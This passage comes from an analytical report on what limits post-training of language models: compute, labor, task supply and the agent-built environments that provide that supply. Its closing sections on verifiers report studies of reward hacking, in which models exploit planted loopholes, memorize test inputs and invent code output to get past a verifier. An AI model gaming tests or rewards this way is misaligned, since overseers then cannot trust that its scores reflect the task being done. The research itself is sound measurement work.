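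Two comparisons within these projects are more informative, but they support different conclusions. Hu and colleagues trained on sets of 7,500 to 57,000 math problems. Training on the smallest set soon stopped improving the results, while larger sets kept improving them. This fits premise 3 and the flattening that Khatri and colleagues saw when they repeated a fixed set of problems. But more compute still helped Zeng, Huang and colleagues, who used only 8,000 problems. When they kept those problems fixed and raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, one model's average score rose by about six points.

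The choice of problems mattered as well as the number. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, RL failed when the problems were too hard for the base model, so the team gave weak models easy problems and strong models hard ones. Hu and colleagues used a language model to estimate each problem's pass rate and removed the problems it always failed or nearly always passed. For the last 100 steps, they trained only on about 13,000 problems that their own model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 tries. This work took little programming, but it did take people who knew which problems a model could learn from.

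*DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, is the best-known project in this group, though its team was not small. It reached 50% on the AIME with the same Qwen base and lists 37 contributors, of whom 18 worked on infrastructure and seven on the dataset. The infrastructure work is software work, but it concerns running the training efficiently, so it isn't environment labor in the sense of premise 2.

### Imitating a stronger model

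Fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model gave higher scores for less money. The s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford, picked 1,000 questions from about 59,000 and collected solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. Fine-tuning a version of Qwen2.5-32B on them took 26 minutes on 16 chips, about seven GPU-hours or $14. The fine-tuned model scored 56.7% on the AIME when the software extended its reasoning. LIMO, a Chinese project, used 817 examples and reported 57.1%.

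DeepSeek did the same with its 800,000 examples, and its version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6%. The developers of inclusionAI's *AReaL* then fine-tuned that model on 200 more examples and got 78.8%. Because so many teams started from the same base model, their AIME scores line up:

| What was done to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model as released) | 4.5% |
| RL on 8,000 problems | 27.2% |
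| RL by DeepSeek with R1-Zero's method | 47.0% |
| RL by the six authors at StepFun and Tsinghua | 48.1% |
| RL by the 37 people at ByteDance and Tsinghua | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| The same, plus 200 more examples | 78.8% |
| For comparison, R1 itself, on a much larger base | 79.8% |

The teams measured their scores in slightly different ways, so a gap of a point or two isn't meaningful, but imitation's lead of more than 20 points over RL is. A lab couldn't get that lead from $14 of computing alone. It depends on examples that contain what R1 learned during more than 100,000 GPU-hours of RL on a base model with about 20 times as many weights. DeepSeek used only 5,000 GPU-hours to generate the examples themselves.

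A later RL experiment also shows that a small team starting from a distilled model inherits most of its result from that model. The code page *Open Reasoner Zero* describes applying the six authors' recipe to a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned from R1's solutions, which raised its score from 69.7% to 75.2%. The same recipe had brought the raw 32-billion-weight base model only to 48.1%.

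Imitation also needs less labor than it seems to. The results with 200, 817 or 1,000 examples suggest that careful selection can replace a great deal of compute, which would support premise 3. But working out which examples to select takes research. OpenThoughts, an open project that built 1.2 million reasoning examples, ran more than 1,000 experiments to settle how to choose questions and solutions. Following the finished recipe takes little compute, but that doesn't include the compute used for those experiments.

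### Whole pipelines and small companies

Matching one exam score is easier than producing a model people would want to use. Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training of the Allen Institute for AI's open models, estimated that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million on post-training Llama 2 in 2023 and more than $50 million on Llama 3.1 in 2024, when about 200 people worked on it. The Llama 3.1 estimate is about 170 times DeepSeek's published cost for R1, but it includes staff and purchased data, while DeepSeek's figure covers only rented chips.

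Most open projects that cover the whole post-training process start from another developer's base model. Lambert's team built Tülu 3 in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and published its data and code for fine-tuning, preference training and RL with checkable answers. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, from late 2025, used 512 chips to fine-tune and run RL on a base model from Z.ai. Amazon's Rufus-Air, from 2026, used only public datasets for fine-tuning. Olmo 3 is the main exception. The Allen Institute also trained its base model, which took about five times as long as post-training.

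Small companies benefit most from post-training because they can focus on one task. OpenPipe used RL to teach an open model to answer questions from an email inbox, and reported that the model beat OpenAI's o3 at that task. The training took about $80 of GPU time and one engineer-week. If that week cost a few thousand dollars, labor was about 98% of the total cost. Labor was almost certainly the constraint, since another $80 of GPU time would have made little difference. Faster coding would help such a company directly, because much of the engineer's week goes into building the inbox, questions and scoring for training.

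Cursor, a small firm, has been more ambitious. Like most of the open pipelines, it builds its coding models on other developers' base models, but post-training one of them took more compute than its pretraining had. This is consistent with a lab that had more good tasks than it had compute to train on them, which is the opposite of premise 3.

### More software tasks, higher scores

Most of these projects used mathematics, where questions with known answers are easy to find. Software engineering is a better test of whether the supply of tasks matters, because somebody has to build the environments first. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 11 authors at Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. The team built 10,169 tasks, each with its own container and tests, from 2,531 public Python projects.

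Their pipeline began with 146,568 code changes that fixed a reported problem and came with tests. It tried to install each project with one standard set of commands, and 123,179 attempts (84%) failed. It then ran the tests before and after each fix, which left about 7% of the original changes.

The paper acknowledges that a single set of commands inevitably loses a lot of usable data, and suggests using agents to set up each project individually. If better setup fixed a quarter of the failed installations, and these passed the later checks at the same rate as the others, the pipeline would gain about 13,400 tasks, more than doubling the dataset. The supply of tasks here depends on routine software work that nobody had time to do by hand.

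The team had several companies' models attempt the tasks and kept the successful attempts as training data. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 8,209 of these raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 6.4% to 38.0%. The training took 12 hours on eight H800 chips, or 96 GPU-hours, which would cost about $200. When the model made eight attempts at each problem and a second model chose the best one, the score rose to 47.0%.

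The score grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of successful attempts and was still rising at 8,209. Zeng, Li and colleagues conclude that good data with working tests remains the main bottleneck for coding agents. The trend supports that conclusion, with three qualifications.

The horizontal axis counts successful attempts, not tasks. Several models attempted many of the same tasks, so the data could grow without new environments. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of a new task from the value of another solution to an old one.

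A logarithmic trend also means that each doubling of the examples adds the same number of points. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 examples would add about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000 did, but would take twice the effort. An agent that produced environments twice as fast would speed up progress along this curve at first, but each additional environment would add less.

The $200 leaves out the larger compute cost, which was for collecting the solutions. The models that supplied them succeeded on between 4% and 20% of their attempts. Dividing each model's successes by its success rate gives about 70,000 attempts. If each attempt used about 20,000 tokens, as attempts at SWE-bench problems did in Erdil and colleagues' estimate, the total would be 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $4,200 at $3 per million or $21,000 at $15. Skywork therefore spent perhaps 20 to 100 times as much on compute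 to collect the solutions as to train on them. The $200 also excludes the labor and compute that went into developing Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and the other models, which Skywork paid only to use.

The software that runs the agent also affects the score. In the paper's tests, a rival model of the same size solved about 31% of SWE-bench Verified, while its makers had reported 40.2% using their own agent software. This nine-point gap is larger than the gains many of these papers report. It makes comparisons between small teams less reliable, but it also shows that careful work on the software around a model can raise scores considerably without new tasks or training.

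### How far the inference goes

The base model explains much of what small teams achieved. *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models with the same RL method. Averaged over six math tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B improved from 10.6% to 22.0%, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.3% before any RL and 55.2% after it. Zeng, Huang and colleagues attribute Qwen's head start to the synthetic data in its pretraining, and found that the larger Qwen models already checked their own work and revised their approach. By starting from Qwen, the small team inherited both Alibaba's compute and its data work, so a good result can't show which of the two was scarce.

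The replications also had a narrow target. They copied R1-Zero, the first stage of R1, which doesn't produce a good assistant on its own. On ArenaHard, a benchmark where another model judges answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and the finished R1 scored 92.3. Between the two, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of ranked answers, two judging models and human annotators. No open project in the table above attempted this later training.

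Narrow training still carried over to other subjects. Hu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and reasoning, and their model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 55.1% to 74.4%. Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same base scored 69.2%. A few people with a good set of checkable problems therefore beat a large company's general post-training on a test that neither had targeted. This is the best single result for premise 3 in this literature, although MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test and measures something close to what the model practiced.

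Reproducing a post-training method costs less than discovering it. Khatri and colleagues' study of how to run RL well used nearly three times as many GPU-hours as R1's training. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the whole effort behind R1 would have used $1.3 million to $3.1 million of compute, compared with $294,000 for the final runs. Neither figure includes the base model. A team reproducing R1 can avoid the extra expense because the R1 paper lists what worked.

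These corrections leave a narrower version of premise 3. Once a good base model and a working method are public, and a program can check the answers, a small team can get most of the way to a known result for a few thousand dollars. Compute doesn't stop it, and much of its success depends on the choice of problems. This applies to a startup that wants an agent for one job, or a lab entering an area where it has hardly any tasks, but not to a lab trying to do something for the first time.

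If it did, small teams would by now be competing with the leading labs, and they aren't. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from large Chinese companies and are still some months behind the leading closed models. The gap doesn't show which input matters more, because those companies have fewer advanced chips than the American labs and also struggle to buy good data. More chips or better environments might each close part of the gap, but open projects can't test either at the scale where the effect would show.

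## Which parts of environment building coding agents speed up

Skywork lost 84% of its candidate coding tasks because one standard set of commands couldn't install the projects, and its team suggested having agents set up each project individually. Several teams built such agents in 2026, and others had agents write simulated office tools, websites and games. These teams' results are the best test so far of premise 4, that coding agents do environment work much faster than people did without them.

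The ideal test would time people doing the same job with and without agents, but hardly anyone has run it. Most of the papers report the agent's success rate and its cost in model fees. Some also train a model on what the agent built.

### Software repositories

Turning an old bug fix into a training task takes a lot of routine work, and the details differ from project to project. Someone has to install the right version of every library the project uses, get the code to compile, and find the command that runs the tests. They also have to write a log parser, a small program that reads the test output and lists which tests passed.

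*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that uses a series of agents to do this work. A preparation agent reads the project's files and picks a starting container with a suitable operating system and programming language. A setup agent installs and compiles the project, searching the web when it runs into unfamiliar errors. A checking agent reviews the test results and sends the project back unless most tests pass. Another agent cuts the history of commands down to the few needed to rebuild the project after an edit, and writes the test command and the log parser. The software then runs the usual check that the original repair makes a failing test pass.

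The team ran the tool on 8,100 problem reports from GitHub, each linked to a code change, in six groups of languages that didn't include Python:

| Stage | Tasks left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 8,100 | |
| A language model judges the description reliable | 3,320 | 41% |
| The project builds | 2,698 | 81% |
| The rebuild commands, test command and parser work | 2,418 | 90% |
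| A test fails before the repair and passes after it | 1,077 | 45% |

The agents failed on 27% of the projects they tried, but flaws in the raw material caused bigger losses, because many descriptions were unreliable and many repairs came without a test that would have caught the bug. If the agents had never failed, and the extra projects had passed the last check at the same rate, the team would have had about 1,480 tasks, 37% more than it did.

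An earlier version of RepoLaunch built 76% of the Python projects it tried, while Skywork's fixed commands installed 16%. If agents had installed 76% of Skywork's projects, and the additional projects had passed later checks at the same rate, its pipeline would have produced nearly five times as many tasks. This is probably the clearest case of agents removing a bottleneck in environment building.

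Each launch cost about $1.70 in model fees, so a finished task cost a little over $5. Vendors charge $200 to $2,000 for a task, but that price also covers inventing and checking the task, plus the vendor's profit. RepoLaunch takes its problems and tests from GitHub, so its tasks can have the faults that Mechanize's staff found in scraped tests.

The tool also works better with a better model. On 152 tasks from hand-checked benchmarks, it built 79.6% of the projects with GPT-5 and 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. The most common remaining failures were projects that ran out of time or memory and projects whose tests the agent couldn't get to run. Li and colleagues say more computing power would mostly fix the time and memory failures.

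The software around the model also affects success rates and cost. *HerAgent* (2026) reports a 70.4% success rate on one set of setup tasks, at $0.12 a task. With the same model, the general-purpose coding agent OpenHands succeeded on 46.3%, at $2.20 a task. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a specialized group of agents got 36 to 49 of 54 scientific projects running, depending on the model, while the agents it was compared with got 20 to 28 running. People had to build these specialized systems first. Five people spent a year refining RepoLaunch, although anyone can now reuse it.

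*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) reports that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all eventually got nearly all of their own programs to run on a clean machine, but some needed up to five times as many rounds of repair as others. Google's agent got the setup right on the first try for 32% of Python programs and 80% of C++ programs.

None of these papers measures how long the same work takes a person. Li and colleagues point out that their benchmark has 1,077 tasks from 431 projects, while an earlier one built by hand has 300 from 41. The comparison shows that agents make larger collections practical, but not how many hours they save.

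Z.ai has trained a leading model on tasks of this kind. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a pipeline built on RepoLaunch that produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine languages. The pipeline first filters reports and code changes with fixed rules and a language model, then sorts them into bug fixes, new features, refactoring and other work. It also adds any requirement the tests rely on to each task's description, so a good solution is less likely to fail over a label the description never mentioned. At RepoLaunch's cost per task, 10,000 tasks would cost roughly $50,000 in model fees, compared with $2 million to $20 million at vendors' prices.

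GLM-5 scored about 20% higher than its predecessor on average across eight benchmarks, but its base model also had twice as many weights, and it was trained with more pretraining data and new RL methods. The report doesn't separate out how much the environments contributed. It does show that a major lab considered agent-built environments good enough to train its main model on.

### Terminal tasks and simulated office tools

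Other kinds of work have no past fix to start from, so the agent has to invent both the task and its environment. GLM-5 also trained on thousands of tasks that a model solves by typing commands in a terminal, and Z.ai made them in two ways.

In the first, people collect seed tasks from real work, and a language model expands them into a large pool of drafts. A construction agent turns each draft into a description, a container and a set of tests. A second agent then improves the result using a checklist written by people, which covers whether the container builds reliably, whether the tests match the description, and whether a model could pass the tests by taking a shortcut. More than 90% of the containers built correctly.

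The other method starts from web pages about programming. An agent writes a task based on a page, runs a validation script on its own work and revises until the script passes. In both methods, people still choose the seeds and write the checklist or the script. Z.ai did not measure how long this took or the gain from terminal tasks alone.

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than RepoLaunch, compares agents' work with an estimate of people's work. The system builds environments for open-source assistants, such as OpenClaw, that handle a user's email, calendar and files. It produces a written task, a set of tools that record every call, and a weighted list of checks.

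A user might ask for a medium-difficulty task with an email service. The parser, a single call to a language model, breaks the request into the actions the assistant must perform, the objects that must exist and the limits it must respect. The generator writes the task, fills the simulated mailbox and chooses the checks. If no simulated version of a service exists, the generator writes one, tests it and asks the user to confirm it. The validator then checks whether the environment is malformed or contradicts itself (for example, by forbidding an action that the scoring requires), whether it leaves out part of the request, and whether the task is impossible, as a request for tomorrow's emails would be. The system tries up to three times before it discards a task.

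To save work, the generator doesn't write a new scoring program for every task. It picks from 15 standard kinds of check, such as whether the assistant made a certain call or created a certain file. Scores follow one formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{safety} \times (0.8 \times \text{completion} + 0.2 \times \text{robustness})$$

Safety is 0 if the assistant did something forbidden and 1 otherwise. Completion is the weighted share of checks it passed. The software makes a quarter of all calls fail at random to simulate service errors, and robustness is the share of these errors that the assistant recovered from. Once people have designed this scheme, each new task costs little. The system made 1,040 environments in 18 hours for $80 in fees, about 8 cents each.

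The team generated 104 tasks to match the 104 in Claw-Eval, a benchmark that people wrote. This took 1.8 hours, and the paper puts the human time at 208 hours, which would make the system about 116 times as fast. However, nobody timed the people, and the 208 hours come from multiplying 104 tasks by an estimated two hours each. The 1.8 hours are machine time and exclude the work on the simulated services, which the team based on Claw-Eval's. If someone spent ten minutes reading each generated task, the review would take about 17 hours of human work and the speedup would fall to about 12 times.

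The paper also describes the generated environments as 13,800 times cheaper than human-made ones. At about 8 cents per generated environment, that implies a human-made one costs about $1,060, or $530 an hour for two hours of work. If the human's time cost $50 an hour instead, the generated environments would be about 1,300 times cheaper.

A language model rated the generated tasks slightly clearer and more coherent than the human-made ones. The paper attributes the difference in coherence to the model not seeing the scoring code of the human-made tasks. The team used the environments to compare assistants and didn't train a model on them, so nobody knows whether they would be good for training.

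### Cloned websites

Training on real websites is risky because a model might place orders or post messages, and a lab can't reset someone else's site after each attempt. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent copy the sites.

The agent, Cursor's command-line tool running GPT-5.2, starts with screenshots of a site. It writes a working copy with its own database and a programming interface for querying that database. It then opens the copy in a browser, clicks through it and fixes what doesn't work. A language model writes about 50 tasks for each site, each with a program that finds the answer through the interface. One task on a copy of an apartment-listing site asks for the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio, and its program runs that search to produce the answer key.

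Each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. The agent failed on 39 of 136 sites. If failures cost as much as successes, a usable copy cost about $5, compared with the $20,000 that Kourabi and Patel give as the usual price. Some failures had simple causes, such as trying to run more than 100 sites on one server. Sites built around video or documents were harder to copy.

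The obvious worry is quality. The lab researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy AI-written copies blamed them for a large number of useless environments. Chae and colleagues checked a sample of their sites, with four computer science graduate students testing the basic functions:

| Function | Worked |
|---|---|
| Navigation and forms | 100% |
| Login | 95% |
| Signup | 94% |
| Filters | 88% |
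| Search | 81% |

If the faults are independent, a task that needs login, search and filters would have all three working about 68% of the time. The students judged that 90% of the generated tasks could be carried out as described, perhaps because the pipeline had already tried each task's program on the site. The verifiers were correct only 76% of the time.

Even so, training on the copies helped. The team had small models attempt the tasks on 97 sites and fine-tuned them on the successful attempts. The table compares this with fine-tuning on ADP, a collection of existing datasets for agents. The first test uses realistic sites that the team excluded from training, and the second uses live websites.

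| Model and test | Before training | With ADP | With the cloned sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Mind2Web-Online | 13.2% | 11.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Mind2Web-Online | 11.4% | 24.1% | 24.6% |

Scores generally rose as the team added more sites, so the researcher's complaint doesn't apply to every rough copy. But these models are tiny and solved almost no tasks before training, whereas GPT-4o, an older model, solved 31.5% of the WebArena-Lite tasks without this training. A leading model can already use a login page, and it might learn little from a rough copy, or learn to exploit its faults.

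Bad sites also waste compute. Each task uses $480 to $2,400 of compute over its lifetime, so training on the 50 tasks for one copy would cost $24,000 to $120,000. Saving $20,000 on the site would make no sense if many of those tasks taught the model nothing.

Chae and colleagues didn't compare their agent with human developers, so their only figure for human work is the market price, and $20,000 may buy a much better site than the agent's.

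*SimWorld Studio* (2026) does something similar with three-dimensional worlds built in Unreal Engine, a game engine. Its agent places buildings and streets, checks for collisions, looks at pictures of the result and makes corrections. A coding agent without special tools scored 0.16 out of 1 for the quality of its worlds. Purpose-built tools raised that to 0.45, and repeated checking added another 0.10. Navigation agents then practiced in the generated worlds. Those whose worlds grew harder as they improved succeeded 18 percentage points more often than agents in a fixed set of worlds, and 40 points more often than untrained agents. The navigation agents improved by collecting written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how the worlds would affect a model whose weights changed. The paper doesn't compare its world-building agent with human builders.

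### Fast simulators

In RL on games and physics problems, running the simulation often takes 50–90% of the training time. Engineers can fix this by rewriting the simulator to run thousands of copies at once on a GPU. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) gave this job to a coding agent that used Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model.

| Simulator | Model fees | Speed compared with the reference |
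|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battles | about $6 | 22,000 times as fast |
| Pong | $0.05 | 42 times |
| Pokémon card game | $4.98 | 6.6 times |
| Game Boy emulator | $0.43 | 1.5 times |
| Physics of a running robot | $3.26 | 1.04 times |

The 22,000-fold gain depends heavily on the comparison. The original Pokémon program was a server for online play that wasn't designed for fast training, while the new version runs thousands of battles at once. The $6 figure is also an extrapolation, since the team had cost records for only 5 of about 30 modules. For the robot, the agent only matched the comparison engine, MJX, which Google's engineers had already optimized. So agents save the most where nobody has yet done the engineering.

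A faster simulator is useful only if it keeps the original's rules, so the method checks each translation in four ways. The agent tests each component alone, then tests them together. Next it plays complete games in both versions with the same moves and random numbers, and compares every step. Finally, the team trains a player in one version and measures how well it does in the other.

The small tests were essential for the robot. With only the full-game comparison, the agent had not succeeded after 42 rounds, because the comparison showed that the robot moved wrongly but not why. With all the checks, the agent finished in five rounds. In the Pokémon translation, the component tests caught 68% of the bugs, the combined tests 24%, and the full games 8%.

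The paper reports that all five simulators passed the last check, but its figures don't support this for the robot simulator. The check allowed an average difference of at most 100 points between versions. Players trained in the fast version scored 1,026 there and 1,133 in the original, a difference of 107. Scores varied so much between runs that this gap could easily be chance, but the data don't show that the two versions are equivalent.

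The training runs used game-playing networks with 2 million or more weights, not language models. At 200 million weights, the fast single-player simulators took at most 4% of the training time because the network had become the slow part. Language models have billions of weights, so a faster game would speed up their training much less. The translations would help more when the model acts many times on a slow program.

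The paper describes the labor saved as "months" of specialized engineering but doesn't measure it. Its related work includes a figure closer to a measurement, from a study of code migration at Google in which language models reduced the effort by about 50%. That would be a twofold speedup on work resembling these translations, at a company where people still review the code.

### Harnesses, data pipelines and RL infrastructure

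Agents can write parts of an evaluation harness, such as RepoLaunch's test commands and log parsers. Repairing this kind of software may be harder. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes a system that automatically reproduces real bugs in agent harnesses, the software that lets a model call tools. Coding agents fixed at most 9% of the 200 bugs it collected, compared with about 41% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

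That low rate is the strongest evidence here against a general speedup, but it has limits. Together AI's open agent reached 42% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, so the agents in this test were probably well behind the best of late 2026. Agent harnesses are also harder to debug than evaluation harnesses, because their behavior depends on a model's replies. The test measured repairs that agents made without human help, and an engineer working with an agent might still save time.

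Data pipelines look more promising. In *DataFlow-Harness* (2026), Claude Code wrote complete pipelines for generating training data. A model fine-tuned on the output did substantially better at mathematics than its base model, even when Claude Code worked without the paper's special platform. The experiment compared two ways of using the agent but did not include a pipeline written by a human engineer.

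Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, did include a comparison with human methods. They asked agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. An agent wrote a selection program, the software trained and tested a model on the chosen examples, and the agent revised its program, for ten rounds. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

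| How the examples were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| No training examples | 28.8 |
| Random choice | 31.9 |
| Two methods published by researchers | 33.2 and 33.3 |
| Claude Code, average of three sessions | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The agents crashed fewer than ten times in more than 500 rounds, but most of the time they adjusted the proportions of different sources instead of trying a new kind of method. When the instructions required them to cite and adapt a published method in every round, one agent combined two existing ideas into a program that beat the published methods with a tenth of the data.

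This shows that an agent's program can match a researcher's, but not how much sooner it is ready, because Kang and colleagues didn't record how long the researchers took. Scores kept rising up to 50 rounds, and every round included a training run, so a lab using agents this way would save labor but use more compute.

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, had agents write programs that selected data, set rewards and ordered the training examples. The average score on four held-out tests was 59.7% with randomly selected mathematics data and 65.6% with the agents' selection. The largest gain, 13 points on the 2025 AIME, means the model solved four more of the exam's 30 questions at least once in 32 tries. Random selection is a much easier baseline to beat than an experienced engineer's choice, and some improvements on the test that guided the agents did not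 carry over to the others.

Agents can build environments for training other agents to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that turned research papers about datasets into 281 executable post-training tasks.

There is much less evidence about the infrastructure for RL itself, the software that schedules rollouts and updates the weights. Z.ai's report on GLM-5 gives an example of what makes it difficult. The model saves computing by attending only to the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions in a text. Fast software for picking those positions didn't always pick the same ones for the same input, and the model got drastically worse after a few steps of RL. Switching to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same answer solved the problem. A programmer can make that change very quickly, so faster coding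 would have saved almost no time. The hard part was tracing the collapse in training to a small inconsistency in much lower-level software.

Z.ai also found that containers sometimes crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, so it logged the cause of each failure and left attempts with these crashes out of training. Agents could presumably help with such work, but neither example measures how much.

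### Measured speedups, step by step

The table uses "speedup" for the human time saved in building something, so the speed of a finished simulator doesn't count.

| Step | Evidence | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Building code projects and test parsers | *RepoLaunch*: 78% of projects built, at $1.70 per attempt. *GLM-5*: over 10,000 environments used in training, with no separate gain reported | None measured |
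| Terminal tasks | *GLM-5*: thousands of tasks used in training, with over 90% of containers building correctly | None measured |
| Simulated office tools | *ClawEnvKit*: 1,040 environments for $80, with no model trained on them | None measured; 116 times by the paper's estimate of human time |
| Cloned websites | Chae and colleagues: $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site, with gains of 6 to 13 points for small models | None measured |
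| Three-dimensional worlds | *SimWorld Studio*: 18 points more success than with fixed worlds | None measured |
| Fast simulators | Karten and colleagues: $0.05 to about $6 each, used to train small game-playing networks | None measured; about 2 times for code migration at Google |
| Repairing agent harnesses | *AgentBug-Smith*: agents fixed at most 9% of 200 bugs | None measured |
| Data pipelines | Kang and colleagues: slightly better results than two published methods. Ding and colleagues: better results than random selection | None measured |
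| RL infrastructure | Z.ai's account of its own debugging, with no test of agents | None measured |

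## Whether agents can also check verifiers and tasks

Once an agent can build an environment for a few dollars, the remaining work is to check that a high score means the model did the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees already found this to be the hard part, and about a quarter of the verifiers on Chae and colleagues' cloned websites were wrong. Faster coding may not increase the supply of usable environments much unless agents can do the checking too.

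### How small errors grow in training

A verifier can pass a wrong attempt (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative).

Suppose a model honestly solves a hard task in 2% of its attempts, and the verifier wrongly passes 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are correct and 9,800 are wrong, and 98 of the wrong ones pass. So 98 of the 298 rewarded attempts are wrong, about a third, even though the verifier judges 99% of attempts correctly. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and the verifier passes a fraction $f$ of wrong attempts, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is:

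$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With the same 1% error rate, that share is 1% on a task the model solves half the time, but 91% on a task it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Harder tasks therefore need much better verifiers. To bring the share down to 5% on the task the model solves 2% of the time, the verifier could pass only about one in 1,000 wrong attempts.

False negatives further raise the share of wrong attempts among those rewarded. If the verifier also rejects half of the correct attempts, it rewards 100 correct attempts and 98 wrong ones.

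With 64 attempts at the 2% task, there is a 13% chance that at least one attempt passes but all the passing ones are wrong, in which case the model learns only from wrong attempts.

The errors then grow if they follow a pattern. Wrong attempts that pass at random have little in common, so their effects on the weights mostly cancel out. But suppose that 1% of attempts use a trick that always passes. These attempts score 1 while honest ones average 0.02, so training makes the trick more common, and it collects more reward at the next step. Honest skill grows more slowly, because each task needs its own solution.

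Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect verifier for decimal arithmetic. Two small models got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with the perfect verifier.

| Error built into the verifier | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Fails correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
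| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right one | Progress stops at a lower score |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Progress stops at a lower score |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Score falls to almost zero |

When the verifier accepted close answers, it was passing nearly all of the models' wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every attempt then got the same score, so GRPO had almost no differences to learn from. The word "python" did more damage because the models associated it with writing code. They learned to write code and then invent its output, which made them worse at arithmetic.

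False negatives did surprisingly little harm. Even a verifier that rejected every answer written in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and the other found a way to confuse the language detector.

A verifier's error rate before training isn't enough to predict how training will go. In one test, a verifier that wrongly accepted close answers on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse. The errors were artificial and the task was simple, so real verifiers could behave differently. Still, a small sample of correct verdicts is weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train on.

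### How often models exploit verifiers

A model can hack its reward by passing the particular tests without solving the general problem, looking up a stored answer, or writing what a judging model tends to score highly. It can do any of these without intending to.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games such as Wordle so that software could detect every use. Across 12 models and four kinds of loophole, models used one in 17.2% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in a game's code in 35% of runs but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 4%. Telling models not to cheat lowered the rate but didn't bring it to zero. A loophole was always available in these games, so the figures don't show how often models cheat in ordinary training.

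*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature but not the tests that used several features together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and the study counts the gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

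The gap was wider for bigger programs. At the 90th percentile of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. Some of the gap is honest failure, because an agent can build each feature properly and still not get them to work together. A verifier made of the visible tests would reward both honest failure and gaming the tests, so the distinction matters little for training.

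Making tasks harder can raise or lower the rate of cheating. For most of the models and text games that Roth and colleagues tested, cheating became more common as the game got harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the opposite for models that had already been through RL. They cheated in 10% to 14% of the LeetCode solutions that passed the visible tests, which was less than on HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems. The paper's explanation is that harder problems are also harder to cheat on successfully. In the text games, the loophole presumably stayed easy to use as the games got harder. A lab that makes its tasks harder therefore also has to make its verifiers harder to fool.

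### Scoring by program, by language model or by both

A program can check what an agent's attempt at a task changed, while a language model can read the whole attempt and make allowances. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its system, Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 simulated applications, each with its own database, and 10,000 tasks. For each task, GPT-5 also wrote a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. In a method that combines the two, GPT-5 reads the attempt and the program's findings, then gives the final verdict.

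The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with each method. The table gives their scores on BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, and on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| Scored by | BFCLv3, 4B | BFCLv3, 8B | BFCLv3, 14B | τ²-bench, 4B | τ²-bench, 8B | τ²-bench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
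| Language model alone | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| Program alone | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Both | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

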